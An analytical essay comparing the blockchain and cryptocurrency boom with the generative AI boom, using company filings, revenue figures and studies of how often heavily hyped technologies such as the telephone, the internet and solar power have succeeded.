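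In the same survey, 73.1% of respondents expected a government to collect tax through a blockchain by 2025. This arguably came true in 2021, when the Swiss canton of Zug began accepting bitcoin for tax bills. The forecast was easier to meet because it required only one enthusiastic government, whereas moving a tenth of the world economy onto blockchains would require whole industries to change.

Later forecasters were no more cautious. PwC's *Time for trust* (2020) predicted that most businesses would use blockchain "in some form" by 2025 and that it would add $1.76 trillion to world GDP by 2030. There is no sign that most businesses used it. Spending was also small. The research firm IDC estimated it at $2.1 billion for 2018 and forecast $9.7 billion a year by 2021, as CryptoSlate's *Cisco Expects $10 Billion Blockchain Market by 2021* reported. By April 2021, IDC expected only $6.6 billion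 for that year.

In 2018 three specialists in evaluating aid programmes, John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, searched the internet for blockchain projects in international development. They found 43, many described in grand terms, but no documented results for any. They contacted several of the firms, and none would share data. *Blockchain Use Case Failure* (Vota, 2018) publicised this as "zero impact found", and Burg objected in the comments that he and his colleagues "did not debunk anything". His objection is fair, since a project can work without anyone publishing an evaluation, and 43 projects found by internet search aren't a random sample. But firms with good results usually want people to know about them, so their silence is some evidence of failure.

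Vota also cites the blogger Gerard's examination of a much-publicised World Food Programme blockchain. Only one organisation was on it, so it was in effect four copies of an ordinary database. A blockchain is most useful when several parties need a common record and none of them trusts another to keep it. If one organisation runs everything, or everyone trusts the same record-keeper, an ordinary database is faster and cheaper. FinDev Gateway's *Closing the “Blockchain for Development” Evidence Gap* (2018) reports that published guides to choosing between the two favour the database in the clear majority of cases. A blockchain also doesn't verify that entries are true, so if a corrupt official registers a stolen field in the thief's name, it preserves the false entry.

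Shipping looked like a much better use for blockchain, because carriers, ports, customs offices and cargo owners all need the same documents and often compete with one another. In 2018 the Danish shipping company Maersk and IBM announced TradeLens, a blockchain system for sharing them. By mid-2019 five of the six largest carriers had joined, and together they carried more than half of the world's container volume, according to ABI Research. Yet in November 2022 Maersk (2022) announced that it and IBM would close the system, saying that they had built "a viable platform" but hadn't achieved full collaboration across the industry, so the business couldn't meet its financial targets. Although the software could let rivals share records without trusting each other, it didn't remove their reluctance to depend on a service that a competitor partly owned.

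The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) didn't have to persuade competitors to cooperate, because it already ran CHESS, the system it wanted to replace. CHESS records who owns Australian shares and settles trades in them. ASX spent about six years on a blockchain-based successor. In November 2022 it stopped work and wrote off A$245–255 million (ASX, 2022), after an independent review by the consultancy Accenture estimated that the software was 63% complete. Accenture found that the interaction between the exchange's requirements and the underlying ledger made the system harder to scale and support. It also found poor coordination between ASX and its supplier, which can ruin any large software project. The first part of the eventual replacement, which doesn't use a blockchain, went live in April 2026 on a platform from Tata Consultancy Services, according to iTnews' *ASX faces $20.5m penalty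 for failed blockchain-based system replacement*.

ASX, the Australian stock exchange, told investors in February 2022 that its blockchain-based upgrade of the CHESS software was "progressing well". CNA's *ASX admits to misleading on CHESS software upgrade* (2026) reports that ASX's own staff had rated the project "red" by late 2021, meaning there were material risks to the delivery date. ASX admitted that the statement was misleading, and the Federal Court penalised it in July 2026, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court penalises Australian share market operator over misleading statement* (2026). Anyone who judged blockchain's progress by such announcements would have been badly misled, even though they came from a stock exchange rather than a start-up.

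Blockchain did find some business uses, though they fall far short of a general business database. Deutsche Börse and Switzerland's SIX both use it in less ambitious projects, according to Euromoney's *What went wrong with the ASX blockchain landmark?*. In *Emerging Tech* (2024), Gartner expected a few specialised uses, such as tracking goods through a supply chain, to survive the "blockchain winter". Many executives had doubts early on. In Deloitte's *Global Blockchain Survey 2018* (2018), 39% called blockchain overhyped, including 44% in the United States, up from 34% in 2016.

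### An asset to hold

Cryptocurrency has done best as an asset. The total value of all cryptocurrencies passed $3 trillion on 22 September 2026 (Daodu, *The Crypto Market Surpasses $3 Trillion*, 2026). By 4 December it had fallen to $1.95 trillion, its first time below $2 trillion in two years, and bitcoin was at about $51,500 (The Business Times, *Crypto market value sinks below US$2 trillion on AI, quantum panic*, 2026). The market had lost more than a third of its value in ten weeks, but it was still worth far more than most people who called it worthless in 2015 would have believed.

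Investors' returns depend heavily on when they bought, as they did with dot-com shares. Someone who paid almost $20,000 for a bitcoin at the peak of December 2017 had still more than doubled their money, while someone who paid $126,000 in October 2025 had lost 59%. Bitcoin pays no interest or dividends, so its holders as a group can take out only what other buyers put in. The same is true of gold, which has kept its value for thousands of years. Bitcoin has so far fulfilled its promise as an asset, although a high price doesn't show that the technology does anything else.

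Stablecoins are the best argument that cryptocurrency has not failed. They are tokens pegged to an ordinary currency, usually the dollar, and the largest issuers back them with reserves of dollars and government debt. Their total value has grown from about $5 billion at the start of 2020 to between $287 billion and $310 billion. Crypto Valley Journal, a trade publication, reports that monthly transfer volume rose 41.4% between January and September 2026, while the price of bitcoin was falling. It attributes much of the use to payments between countries, particularly in Asia. GIZ, Germany's development agency, had earlier named cross-border remittances as one of the few simple uses of blockchain that worked in practice.

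People who send wages home in stablecoins are using cryptocurrency as money, which partly fulfills the first promise. But Nakamoto wanted money that needed no trusted institution, and stablecoin holders must trust the company that keeps the dollars. Traders also use stablecoins to move between other cryptocurrencies, so transfer volume overstates how much people use them to pay for things.

### The two booms side by side

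The figures for the two booms vary a lot in quality. The best AI figures are in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. American rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in such a filing, but not the half-year accounts. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures come from its own statements and the press.

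The estimate of cryptocurrency users comes from a16z crypto, which invests in the industry. The figures for Coinbase, the largest American exchange, come from its reports, and the fraud figure comes from complaints to the FBI. The share of firms using AI comes from the US Census Bureau's business survey.

| Measure | Cryptocurrency | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | 40–70 million a month (investor's estimate, 2025) | Over 900 million a week for ChatGPT (company claim, February 2026) |
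| Paying customers | 11.4 million people a month traded on Coinbase at its 2021 peak | 50 million ChatGPT subscribers (company claim, February 2026); 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year to Anthropic (prospectus, September 2026) |
| Revenue | Coinbase: $7.8 billion in 2021, $3.2 billion in 2022, mostly from trading | Anthropic: $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly from use (no audit required); OpenAI: $10 billion in the third quarter (press report, unaudited) |
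| Firms using it | No reliable count | About one in five in the United States |
| Capital spending | Over $30 billion of venture capital in 2021 | Over $400 billion by four technology companies in 2025, some of it not for AI |
| Fraud | $9.3 billion of reported losses in the United States in 2024 | No comparable total |

AI has far more users than cryptocurrency, but a weekly user may ask a chatbot one question and pay nothing. The share of firms using AI depends on which firms are surveyed. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of organisations said they regularly used some kind of AI in at least one part of the business. The Census Bureau's much lower figure is a better guide to the whole economy because its sample includes many small firms. Both surveys count a firm as a user whether it has rebuilt its operations around AI or has one employee who drafts emails with it, and neither measures productivity.

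OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in "annualized" revenue, nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* article that relies on unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. However, OpenAI's finance chief has said on the record that the figure was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Annualized revenue combines current subscriptions with a projection of recent use, rather than counting money received over a year, so OpenAI could have $50 billion of it after a quarter in which it took in $10 billion.

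The fraud row doesn't compare like with like, because many of the FBI's cases are ordinary investment or romance scams in which the victim paid in cryptocurrency. But there was also a great deal of fraud inside the industry. The exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and a court later sentenced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison. AI has had smaller scandals of this kind. In 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when workers in the Philippines did so by hand. Criminals also use AI to deceive people. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. This kind of fraud does serious harm, but it relies on the technology working, so it isn't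 evidence that AI's promoters are lying.

### The same investors and the same slogans

Sceptics are right that the two booms share people and money. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz raised a $4.5 billion cryptocurrency fund in 2022 and has also invested in OpenAI. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, began by mining cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, and the administrators of its bankruptcy sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Investors now seem to be moving from cryptocurrency to AI, since The Business Times lists money flowing into AI shares among the reasons for bitcoin's fall.

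The slogans are similar too. The World Economic Forum's *Blockchain* (2017) said the technology could soon bring an internet era "even more disruptive and transformative than the current one". Anthropic's prospectus calls AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history", according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Both booms also involve a fear of missing out. In December 2017 the Long Island Iced Tea Corporation renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its shares roughly tripled within a day. Zuckerberg expresses a more sophisticated version of the same fear when he says that the greater risk with AI is spending too little.

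A more specific charge is that AI companies pay each other with the same money. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services, and that Anthropic has a similar arrangement with Google. If Amazon invests a dollar and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's computers, Amazon reports a dollar of revenue although no outside customer has paid anything. An extreme precedent is FTX, whose sister company, Alameda, counted among its assets billions of dollars' worth of a token that FTX had created.

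The size of the commitments strengthens the sceptics' case. Anthropic's computing contracts could reach $807 billion, according to a *New York Times* tally described in Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion. Anthropic can cancel some of its contracts, but under others it must pay even if it doesn't use the computers, while many of its own customers can leave whenever they like. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

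### Use that doesn't depend on a rising price

Defenders of the AI boom reply that its customers are buying something to use. A company that pays Anthropic to write code can't resell that computing time at a profit next year, so it has no reason to pay unless it expects the code to be worth the money. Customers also tend to spend more over time. The Indian Express reports that customers who had spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were now spending about $900 on average, even after counting those who had cut back or left.

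A business can still attract customers by selling below cost, in which case its revenue depends on investors' optimism. As a rough check, dividing Anthropic's revenue by its total operating costs gives the share of those costs that customers covered, which was 11% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 96% in the first half of 2026. Its operating loss for that half-year was $693 million. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a much larger net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic owed some investors debt that would convert into shares, and the recorded value of that debt rose with the company's valuation.

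OpenAI is in a weaker position, with less revenue than Anthropic and much larger losses. But Anthropic's revenue may not keep covering its costs as its computing contracts grow. If it spent the full $807 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay about $81 billion a year. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The company therefore needs more growth just to pay for its computing. Investors could lose a great deal if that growth doesn't come, whether or not AI shares are a bubble today.

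Cryptocurrency businesses have already been through several crashes, which showed how much they relied on rising prices. When prices fell in 2022, Coinbase's revenue dropped by 59%, because people had been paying it mainly to trade. Stablecoins, the part of the industry people have most reason to use when prices are falling, held up better in 2026.

Generative AI hasn't yet been through a comparable crash. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources blamed OpenAI's slowdown in late 2026 largely on a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. This is slight evidence that demand comes from real use, since customers who care about a model's quality are presumably using it. A harder test would come if investors stopped covering losses and AI companies had to raise their prices. Firms that save an hour of a programmer's time for a few dollars would probably pay twice as much, but most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing,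 and nobody knows how many would start paying.

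## How often do heralded technologies transform society?

Sceptics cite nuclear power, molecular nanotechnology, virtual reality and cryptocurrency because those technologies disappointed, so the four cases can't show how common disappointment is. To find out, someone would have to list heralded technologies regardless of how they turned out, then count the ones that transformed society. No published study seems to have done this. Researchers have measured other things, such as how many technologies recovered from a slump in interest, how many came into wide use, how large their markets grew, and how many predictions about them came true.

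### Counts from Gartner's charts

The best-known count began as a LinkedIn article, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which Machine Learning Times republished. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist who had worked at VMware and Netscape, wrote it because he wanted to know how well Gartner's yearly hype cycle charts had held up and, he says, could find no useful retrospective.

The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had very different outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software into reusable parts, became so common that programmers hardly notice it. "Emergent computing" disappeared. Speech recognition seemed nearly ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

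Mullany found more than 200 different technologies on Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016. Over 50 of them appeared in only one year. Among those that Gartner tracked for several years, about a fifth became obsolete before they had any mainstream success. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved through the phases in roughly the expected order. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well".

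A technology that disappears from the chart hasn't necessarily failed, because Gartner may have renamed it or merged it with another. Funk complains that science magazines forecast essentially the same technologies each year under different names, and anyone who counts names will mistake a name change for a failure. Mullany also noticed that Gartner missed most of the period's important technologies until they were well on their way to adoption. Its charts therefore show what analysts were excited about, which only partly overlaps with what became important.

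In August 2024 *The Economist* extended Mullany's work in an article on falling enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle to widespread adoption, and that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough of disillusionment never recover.

Together these two figures imply a third. If six in ten of the technologies in the trough never recover, four in ten do. Those four in ten make up a fifth of all the technologies, so about half of all the technologies must have entered the trough (0.4 × 50% = 20%). This assumes that both estimates describe the same set and that every technology that recovered also reached widespread adoption. Out of 100 technologies, the result would be:

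| What happened | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Entered the trough and recovered | 20 |
| Entered the trough and did not recover | 30 |
| Never entered the trough | 50 |

The last row includes both technologies that spread without a slump and technologies that never caught on. *The Economist* wrote that "lots of tech" spreads without a slump but didn't say how much. The overall rate of widespread adoption is therefore between 20%, if none of the 50 technologies in that row spread, and 70%, if all of them did.

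The magazine's figure of a fifth is the share of technologies that succeeded after a boom and a slump. It leaves out every technology that succeeded more smoothly, so it doesn't mean that only a fifth of hyped technologies succeed. The six-in-ten figure is useful for judging whether a technology in the trough will recover. On these estimates, it has about a 40% chance, which is much worse than blockchain's promoters suggested when they pointed to the curve, but far from hopeless.

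Gartner does allow for failure in its charts. Gerard notes that the company's 2018 guide to them includes the label "obsolete before plateau" for technologies that will fail in the market or lose to a competitor. But Gartner's analysts apply the label in advance, so it is also a forecast that needs to be checked.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) gives a much more favourable count, citing an analysis of 151 technologies by Kaivo-oja (2020). Most of them reportedly went through all five phases of Gartner's hype cycle before gaining widespread acceptance. But Kaivo-oja took the technologies' positions from Gartner's charts for 2008 to 2017. Gartner's analysts place every technology somewhere on a curve they have already drawn, so anyone using those charts is bound to find technologies moving along it. The count reflects changes in Gartner's opinions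 and is weak evidence of how many people used the technologies.

### Tests that use other data

Researchers can avoid this circularity by comparing Gartner's charts with evidence that Gartner didn't produce. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined the company's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They then checked three of the technologies (tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it) against the number of news articles and online searches about them. The comparison led them to "strongly criticize" Gartner's method, and they urged the company to base its charts on an explicit mathematical model.

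Three technologies are far too few for a base rate, but these three fared very differently. Solar panels generated about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the energy think tank Ember. Tidal power still generates a negligible share. The most ambitious American attempt at coal gasification was the Kemper plant in Mississippi, whose owner gave up on the process in 2017 after the plant's cost had reached about $7.5 billion. An energy company reading the charts in 2009 would have needed to know which of the three would get much cheaper, and the curves of expectations didn't show that.

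Dedehayir and Steinert, whose results also conflicted with Gartner's reports, suggested that researchers still look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but within older models of a technology's life cycle and without assuming that every technology has all three. Two years earlier, *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) had noted that the hype cycle had little experimental support in the literature. It proposed a theoretical explanation for curves of this kind and reported a rough match with publications on organic light-emitting diodes, now common in phone screens. A match with one successful technology shows that such curves exist, but not how common they are.

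Even a genuine recovery in expectations may have little to do with the technology. In *Mirage of maturity* (2026), Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argue that social dynamics alone can make expectations rise, fall and rise again, whether or not the technology is maturing or spreading. Enthusiasm for cryptocurrency, for example, collapsed after 2017 and again in 2022 and recovered both times, though very few people in rich countries began paying for things with it. Anyone counting successes should therefore rely on use or sales and treat renewed press coverage as weak evidence.

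### Market size as a measure of success

Funk judges technologies by their sales. His market figures for graphene and carbon nanotubes are tiny compared with the trillion-dollar forecast for nanotechnology. He also cites nuclear fusion, on which the US government had spent more than $30 billion (in 2017 dollars) by 2019 and European governments a similar amount. That spending had not produced any electricity for sale. Sales have advantages as a measure because they come with dates and anyone can compare them between technologies.

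But Funk doesn't give a success rate. He contrasts recent disappointments with technologies that companies brought to market in the 1950s and 1960s, including transistors, integrated circuits, lasers, magnetic storage and LEDs. He thinks fewer technologies based on new science now reach the market, and he has some evidence. Venture capital funding for semiconductors, fibre optics, mobile communications and medical instruments fell sharply between 2002–03 and 2016–17. Economists have also found that achieving the same improvement in microprocessors, crop yields or new drugs takes many more researchers than it once did.

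If he is right, a base rate taken from the middle of the twentieth century would be too high for today. But to show that the rate has fallen, he would need to count the failures of the 1950s as well as the successes. One of many was a nuclear-powered aircraft, on which the US government spent about $1 billion before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Hardly anyone remembers the project now, and forgetting such failures makes the period look more successful than it was.

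The result also depends on when the count is made. In 2019 Funk included electric vehicles among his overhyped technologies and described their market penetration as modest. That was accurate, since they made up only about 2.5% of new cars sold worldwide, but by 2024 their share was above 20%, according to the International Energy Agency. AI has grown even faster. OpenMind's comparison of market sizes put all AI revenue at $17 billion around 2020, and Anthropic alone took in nearly as much in the first half of 2026. Someone who scored both technologies in 2019 or 2020 would have counted them as disappointments.

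The size of a technology's market is not a reliable measure of its effect on society. The contraceptive pill changed when people have children and how many women have careers, yet its sales are small compared with those of soft drinks. Free products such as Wikipedia hardly appear in sales figures. Sales figures are most useful for testing promises about market size, which are usually the promises investors care about.

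### Predictions with deadlines

Lists of old predictions avoid one of the worst problems with counting technologies, because the forecasters chose the items before anyone could know how they would turn out. The classic example is in *The Year 2000* (1967), where Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Some now sound obvious, such as many uses for lasers, widespread business computers and perhaps even "two-way pocket phones". Others included human hibernation for months or years, programmed dreams, and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

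In 1967, Kahn and Wiener made 100 predictions and called all of them very likely. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that a panel judged fewer than half to be good forecasts that came true by 2000. A reader in 1967 would therefore have done better to treat "very likely" as slightly worse than even odds.

Success rates varied widely by field. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications succeeded, while every other field scored below 50%. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in the underlying technology. Computer chips kept getting cheaper and more powerful throughout the period, so forecasters who assumed this would continue could predict which products would become affordable. The cost of human hibernation followed no comparable trend.

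The 80% is a reason to take forecasts of what computers will be able to do more seriously than forecasts in other fields, but it isn't the probability that a computing technology such as AI will transform society. Although the prediction that businesses would use computers everywhere came true, it was about use, not effects on society. Kahn and Wiener's successes also include some modest products, and a panel gives the same credit for a pager as for a technology that reorganises the economy.

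A larger set of predictions comes from Japan, where the government has regularly asked large numbers of experts when particular developments will happen. The first survey, in 1971, covered 644 topics. When researchers checked them about 20 years later, roughly two-thirds had come true at least in part, but fewer than a third in full. The survey can therefore make expert forecasts look good or bad, depending on how partial successes are counted.

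In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had experts assess 1990s forecasts of the military weapons and equipment of 2020. They rated overall accuracy as quite high by several measures. As in Albright's study, forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon.

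Part of the reason may be that armed forces buy equipment slowly and pay for its development themselves. A well-informed author in 1995 could read about a drone or sensor already in a laboratory and reasonably expect soldiers to have it by 2020. A company selling headsets to the public has no guaranteed buyer like the armed forces. The military record shows that specialists can forecast technology decades ahead under favourable conditions, but it is a poor guide to how consumer products or whole economies will change.

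### The argument over futurists

Most of these forecasters were experts making fairly narrow predictions. Claims that AI will transform civilisation more closely resemble the predictions of futurists, who describe what life as a whole will be like decades ahead. Two writers examined the futurists' record in 2022 and reached very different conclusions.

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether people's predictions about the decades ahead have been too poor to justify making more. He asked the forecasting consultancy Arb Research to collect and grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he judged Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's poor, with Clarke's in between. He concluded only that this mixed record doesn't show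 that careful long-range forecasting is hopeless, since the three writers mostly weren't trying to make careful forecasts.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, thought the grading behind Karnofsky's essay was too generous. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he graded several well-known futurists much more harshly, giving the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% for accuracy and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Two people who don't make a living as futurists did far better by his count. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had written about where his industry was heading, got 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who publishes his bets, got 100%.

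A high score like Caplan's is impressive only if the predictions were hard to get right, and many of his bets were that a dramatic change would not happen. Someone who always bets that way will be right nearly every time but will miss every transformation. Scott Alexander makes the same complaint about experts who merely repeat a reliable rule.

Kurzweil's apparent accuracy depends heavily on who grades him. He marked 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and declared 86% entirely or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to assess 105 of his predictions for 2019, they judged 24% to be true or weakly true. These two sets cover different years, and Luu, who arrived at 7%, made his own selection, so the three percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap between 86% and 7% is large enough that any figure for Kurzweil's accuracy should be quoted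 along with who measured it.

Detailed predictions also fail more often than the general expectations behind them. Suppose a futurist predicts that most people will carry a computer, control it by voice, and have it built into their clothes. If each part independently has a 60% chance of coming true, the whole prediction has only about a 22% chance. A strict grader would mark it wrong because most people don't have computers built into their clothes, even though they do carry smartphones. Luu's low scores are therefore a good reason to distrust a famous futurist's dates and details, but a weaker reason to reject a broad claim, such as that computers will become much more important.

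Karnofsky and Luu were to some extent answering different questions. Karnofsky asked whether the record rules out useful long-range forecasting, which it doesn't, while Luu asked whether well-known futurists have been accurate. By any strict standard, most of the ones he graded haven't been. Someone who accepts both answers would still need to find forecasters with better methods than Kurzweil's, and there are very few to learn from.

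### Which range is defensible?

The results differ mainly because the researchers counted different things.

| Definition of success | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread adoption after a boom and a slump | Breakthrough technologies (*The Economist*) | About 20% |
| Recovery after entering the trough | Technologies that entered it (*The Economist*) | About 40% |
| Widespread adoption by any route | Breakthrough technologies (implied by *The Economist*'s figures) | Between 20% and 70% |
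| Came true by 2000 | Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations (Albright) | Under 50% overall; about 80% in computing and communications |
| Came true within about 20 years | 644 topics in Japan's 1971 survey | Under a third in full; about two-thirds at least in part |
| Came true by 2020 | Military forecasts from the 1990s (Kott and Perconti) | "Quite high" |
| Came true as stated | Predictions by Kurzweil and Kaku (Luu) | 7% and 3% |
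| Transformed society | No study found | Unknown |

A starting estimate of 30% to 50% is reasonable for widespread adoption. It has to be above 20%, because some technologies spread without a slump. But there is no sign that nearly all the technologies that avoided a slump succeeded. Albright's result is similar, although he scored predictions rather than technologies.

Nobody has measured how often heralded technologies transform society. The closest thing to a list of successes is in *Economic Transformations* (2005), in which the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar name 24 general-purpose technologies since the beginnings of farming. Seven date from the twentieth century, including the motor vehicle, the computer and the internet. The 24 also include nanotechnology, which they assigned to the twenty-first century before it had transformed anything. More importantly, they didn't list the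 technologies that people expected to transform society but that failed to. Without a count of those failures, we can't tell whether the seven successes came from 20 heralded technologies or 500.

As a rough illustration, suppose a scorer decides that four of the 200 or so technologies in Mullany's data, such as the smartphone and cloud computing, changed how most people live or work, a rate of 2%. But most technologies on Gartner's charts are fairly specialised, and nobody claimed that they would change the world. If promoters made that claim for only 20 of the 200, and all four successes were among the 20, the rate for technologies heralded as transformative is 20%.

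Both the four and the 20 are guesses, so the range from 2% to 20% is an informed judgement, but it is enough to rule out some starting probabilities. A forecaster who starts at 50% because the internet succeeded is ignoring most of Gartner's list, and one who starts at 0.1% would have to explain why the smartphone and cloud computing are among only a couple of hundred candidates. The choice of starting probability within the range also matters a great deal. Evidence strong enough to raise a starting probability of 10% to 36%, as in the earlier example, would raise 2% to only about 9% but 20% to about 56%.

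## Which technologies were dismissed as overhyped and then changed society?

If between 2% and 20% of hyped technologies transform society, someone who dismisses all of them will usually be right but occasionally be badly wrong. Experts dismissed the telephone before it worked well. Critics dismissed the internet during a boom, and the crash that followed seemed to prove them right. Official forecasters accepted that solar power worked but for years underestimated how fast it would grow.

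### The telephone

The first telephone deserved some scepticism. The device that Alexander Graham Bell tested in March 1876 carried sound in only one direction, so nobody could hold a conversation over it. *A Web Around the World, Part 5* (2022) adds that anyone who leaned over the transmitter inhaled fumes from a bowl of liquid.

Later that year, Bell's backer Gardiner Hubbard offered the railway lawyer Chauncey Depew a one-sixth share in the invention for $10,000. Depew asked William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, for advice, and Orton told him there was nothing in it "except as a toy". Wondermark's *True Stuff* takes this from Depew's 1924 memoir, so the exact words are uncertain. The better-known Western Union memo rejecting the telephone is a fabrication.

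Orton had his own reasons to discourage Depew. He hated Hubbard, who had campaigned against Western Union, and he warned that if Bell's device worked, Western Union would use its own patents to take the business away. The next year, the company began producing telephones designed by Thomas Edison. Sceptics, like promoters, can have money at stake, and Orton's remark is poor evidence of what he expected.

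Futility Closet's *Hello?* (2009) reproduces the testimony that William Preece, electrician to the British Post Office, gave to a House of Commons committee on 2 May 1879. Asked whether the public would widely adopt the telephone, he said, "I think not", because Britain had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys, and things of that kind". His employer ran the national telegraph, which competed with the telephone, but he had a point about cost. *Troublesome telephony*, a history of the early British exchanges, puts a year's subscription at £15 to £20 in most towns. The youngest telegraph boys earned seven shillings a week, or about £18 a year, and could also carry parcels. One Leeds solicitor gave up his telephone because he could visit most of the people he called in less time than it took to reach them by phone.

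Preece was right for at least a decade but wrong in the long run. The article's counts of British telephone lines, taken between 1889 and 1892, add up to about 38,500, or roughly one for every thousand people. By about 1910, there were seven million telephones in the United States and three million elsewhere, according to Casson's *The History of the Telephone*.

Investors were doubtful too. In mid-1879, National Bell tried to sell $100 shares and got only about $50 for each (Goldfarb and Kirsch, *Bubbles and Crashes*). Within months, the last of those shares sold for $600. By then, Western Union had agreed to leave the telephone business to Bell, in a contract that split the industry in two (Hochfelder, 2011, *Constructing an Industrial Divide*). The low price in 1879 may therefore have reflected doubts about whether Bell's company could survive against a rich competitor, more than doubts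 about the telephone.

### The internet

Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist, had been online for two decades when he attacked the internet in *Newsweek* in February 1995. He called it "trendy and oversold" and wrote that no online database would replace a daily newspaper, according to Elon University's predictions database. He also doubted that people would shop online, because the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople.

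Much of this was a fair description of the internet at the time, but Stoll wrongly assumed that it would stay that way. The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, ‘Newsweek’ takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017) points out that by the end of 1995, Amazon had started selling books, Alaska Airlines had started selling tickets online, and the search engine AltaVista had made it easier to find things. In 2010 Stoll called the column a "howler".

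In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (1998), the economist Paul Krugman predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically because most people "have nothing to say to each other". He wrote that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. He later told Snopes that he had been trying to be provocative and "got it wrong".

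Krugman's argument was a version of the argument from past hype. He went through the 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely in 1967 and found that only about a third had happened. He concluded that technology usually disappoints, and told readers to "never mind the hype". But he also noticed that the successes were mainly in information processing, which includes the internet, and Albright's panel later found the same pattern. Krugman's data were good, but he took his base rate from all 100 innovations, which was too broad a class for forecasting the internet.

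BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* defends Krugman's prediction that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had, though not his prediction that growth in internet use would slow. Official statistics give the economic prediction some support, since American productivity growth slowed again after about 2004. Still, it is hard to name an industry that the fax machine reorganised as thoroughly as the internet reorganised music, travel or advertising.

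For a while, the dot-com crash seemed to support the sceptics. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value, and Goldfarb and Kirsch calculate that after inflation it didn't recover until January 2018. The online toyshop eToys was worth $7.7 billion in February 2000, though its revenue in 1999 had been only $30 million. It closed in March 2001.

Meanwhile, people used the internet more. Online retail sales in the United States rose from about $28 billion in 2000 to about $45 billion in 2002, according to the Census Bureau. The number of internet users worldwide grew from roughly 400 million in 2000 to a billion in 2005. By contrast, Coinbase lost more than half its revenue when cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022.

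### Solar power

Enthusiasts overestimated solar power long before official forecasters underestimated it. Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. In 1979 President Carter set a goal of getting 20% of America's energy from the sun and other renewable sources by 2000. The actual share was about 6%, mostly from dams and burning wood, so solar power would have looked like a disappointment in 2000.

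*The Economist*'s essay *Sun Machines* (2024) reports that in 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. Greenpeace, which many people thought unrealistic, had projected 921 GW by 2030, but capacity reached 1,419 GW in 2023.

The IEA's projection implied growth of about 12% a year, while actual growth to 2023 averaged about 34%. The agency's main scenarios showed what would happen if governments roughly kept to their existing policies, and it didn't present them as forecasts. Many readers used them as forecasts anyway. Edition after edition showed yearly installations levelling off soon after publication.

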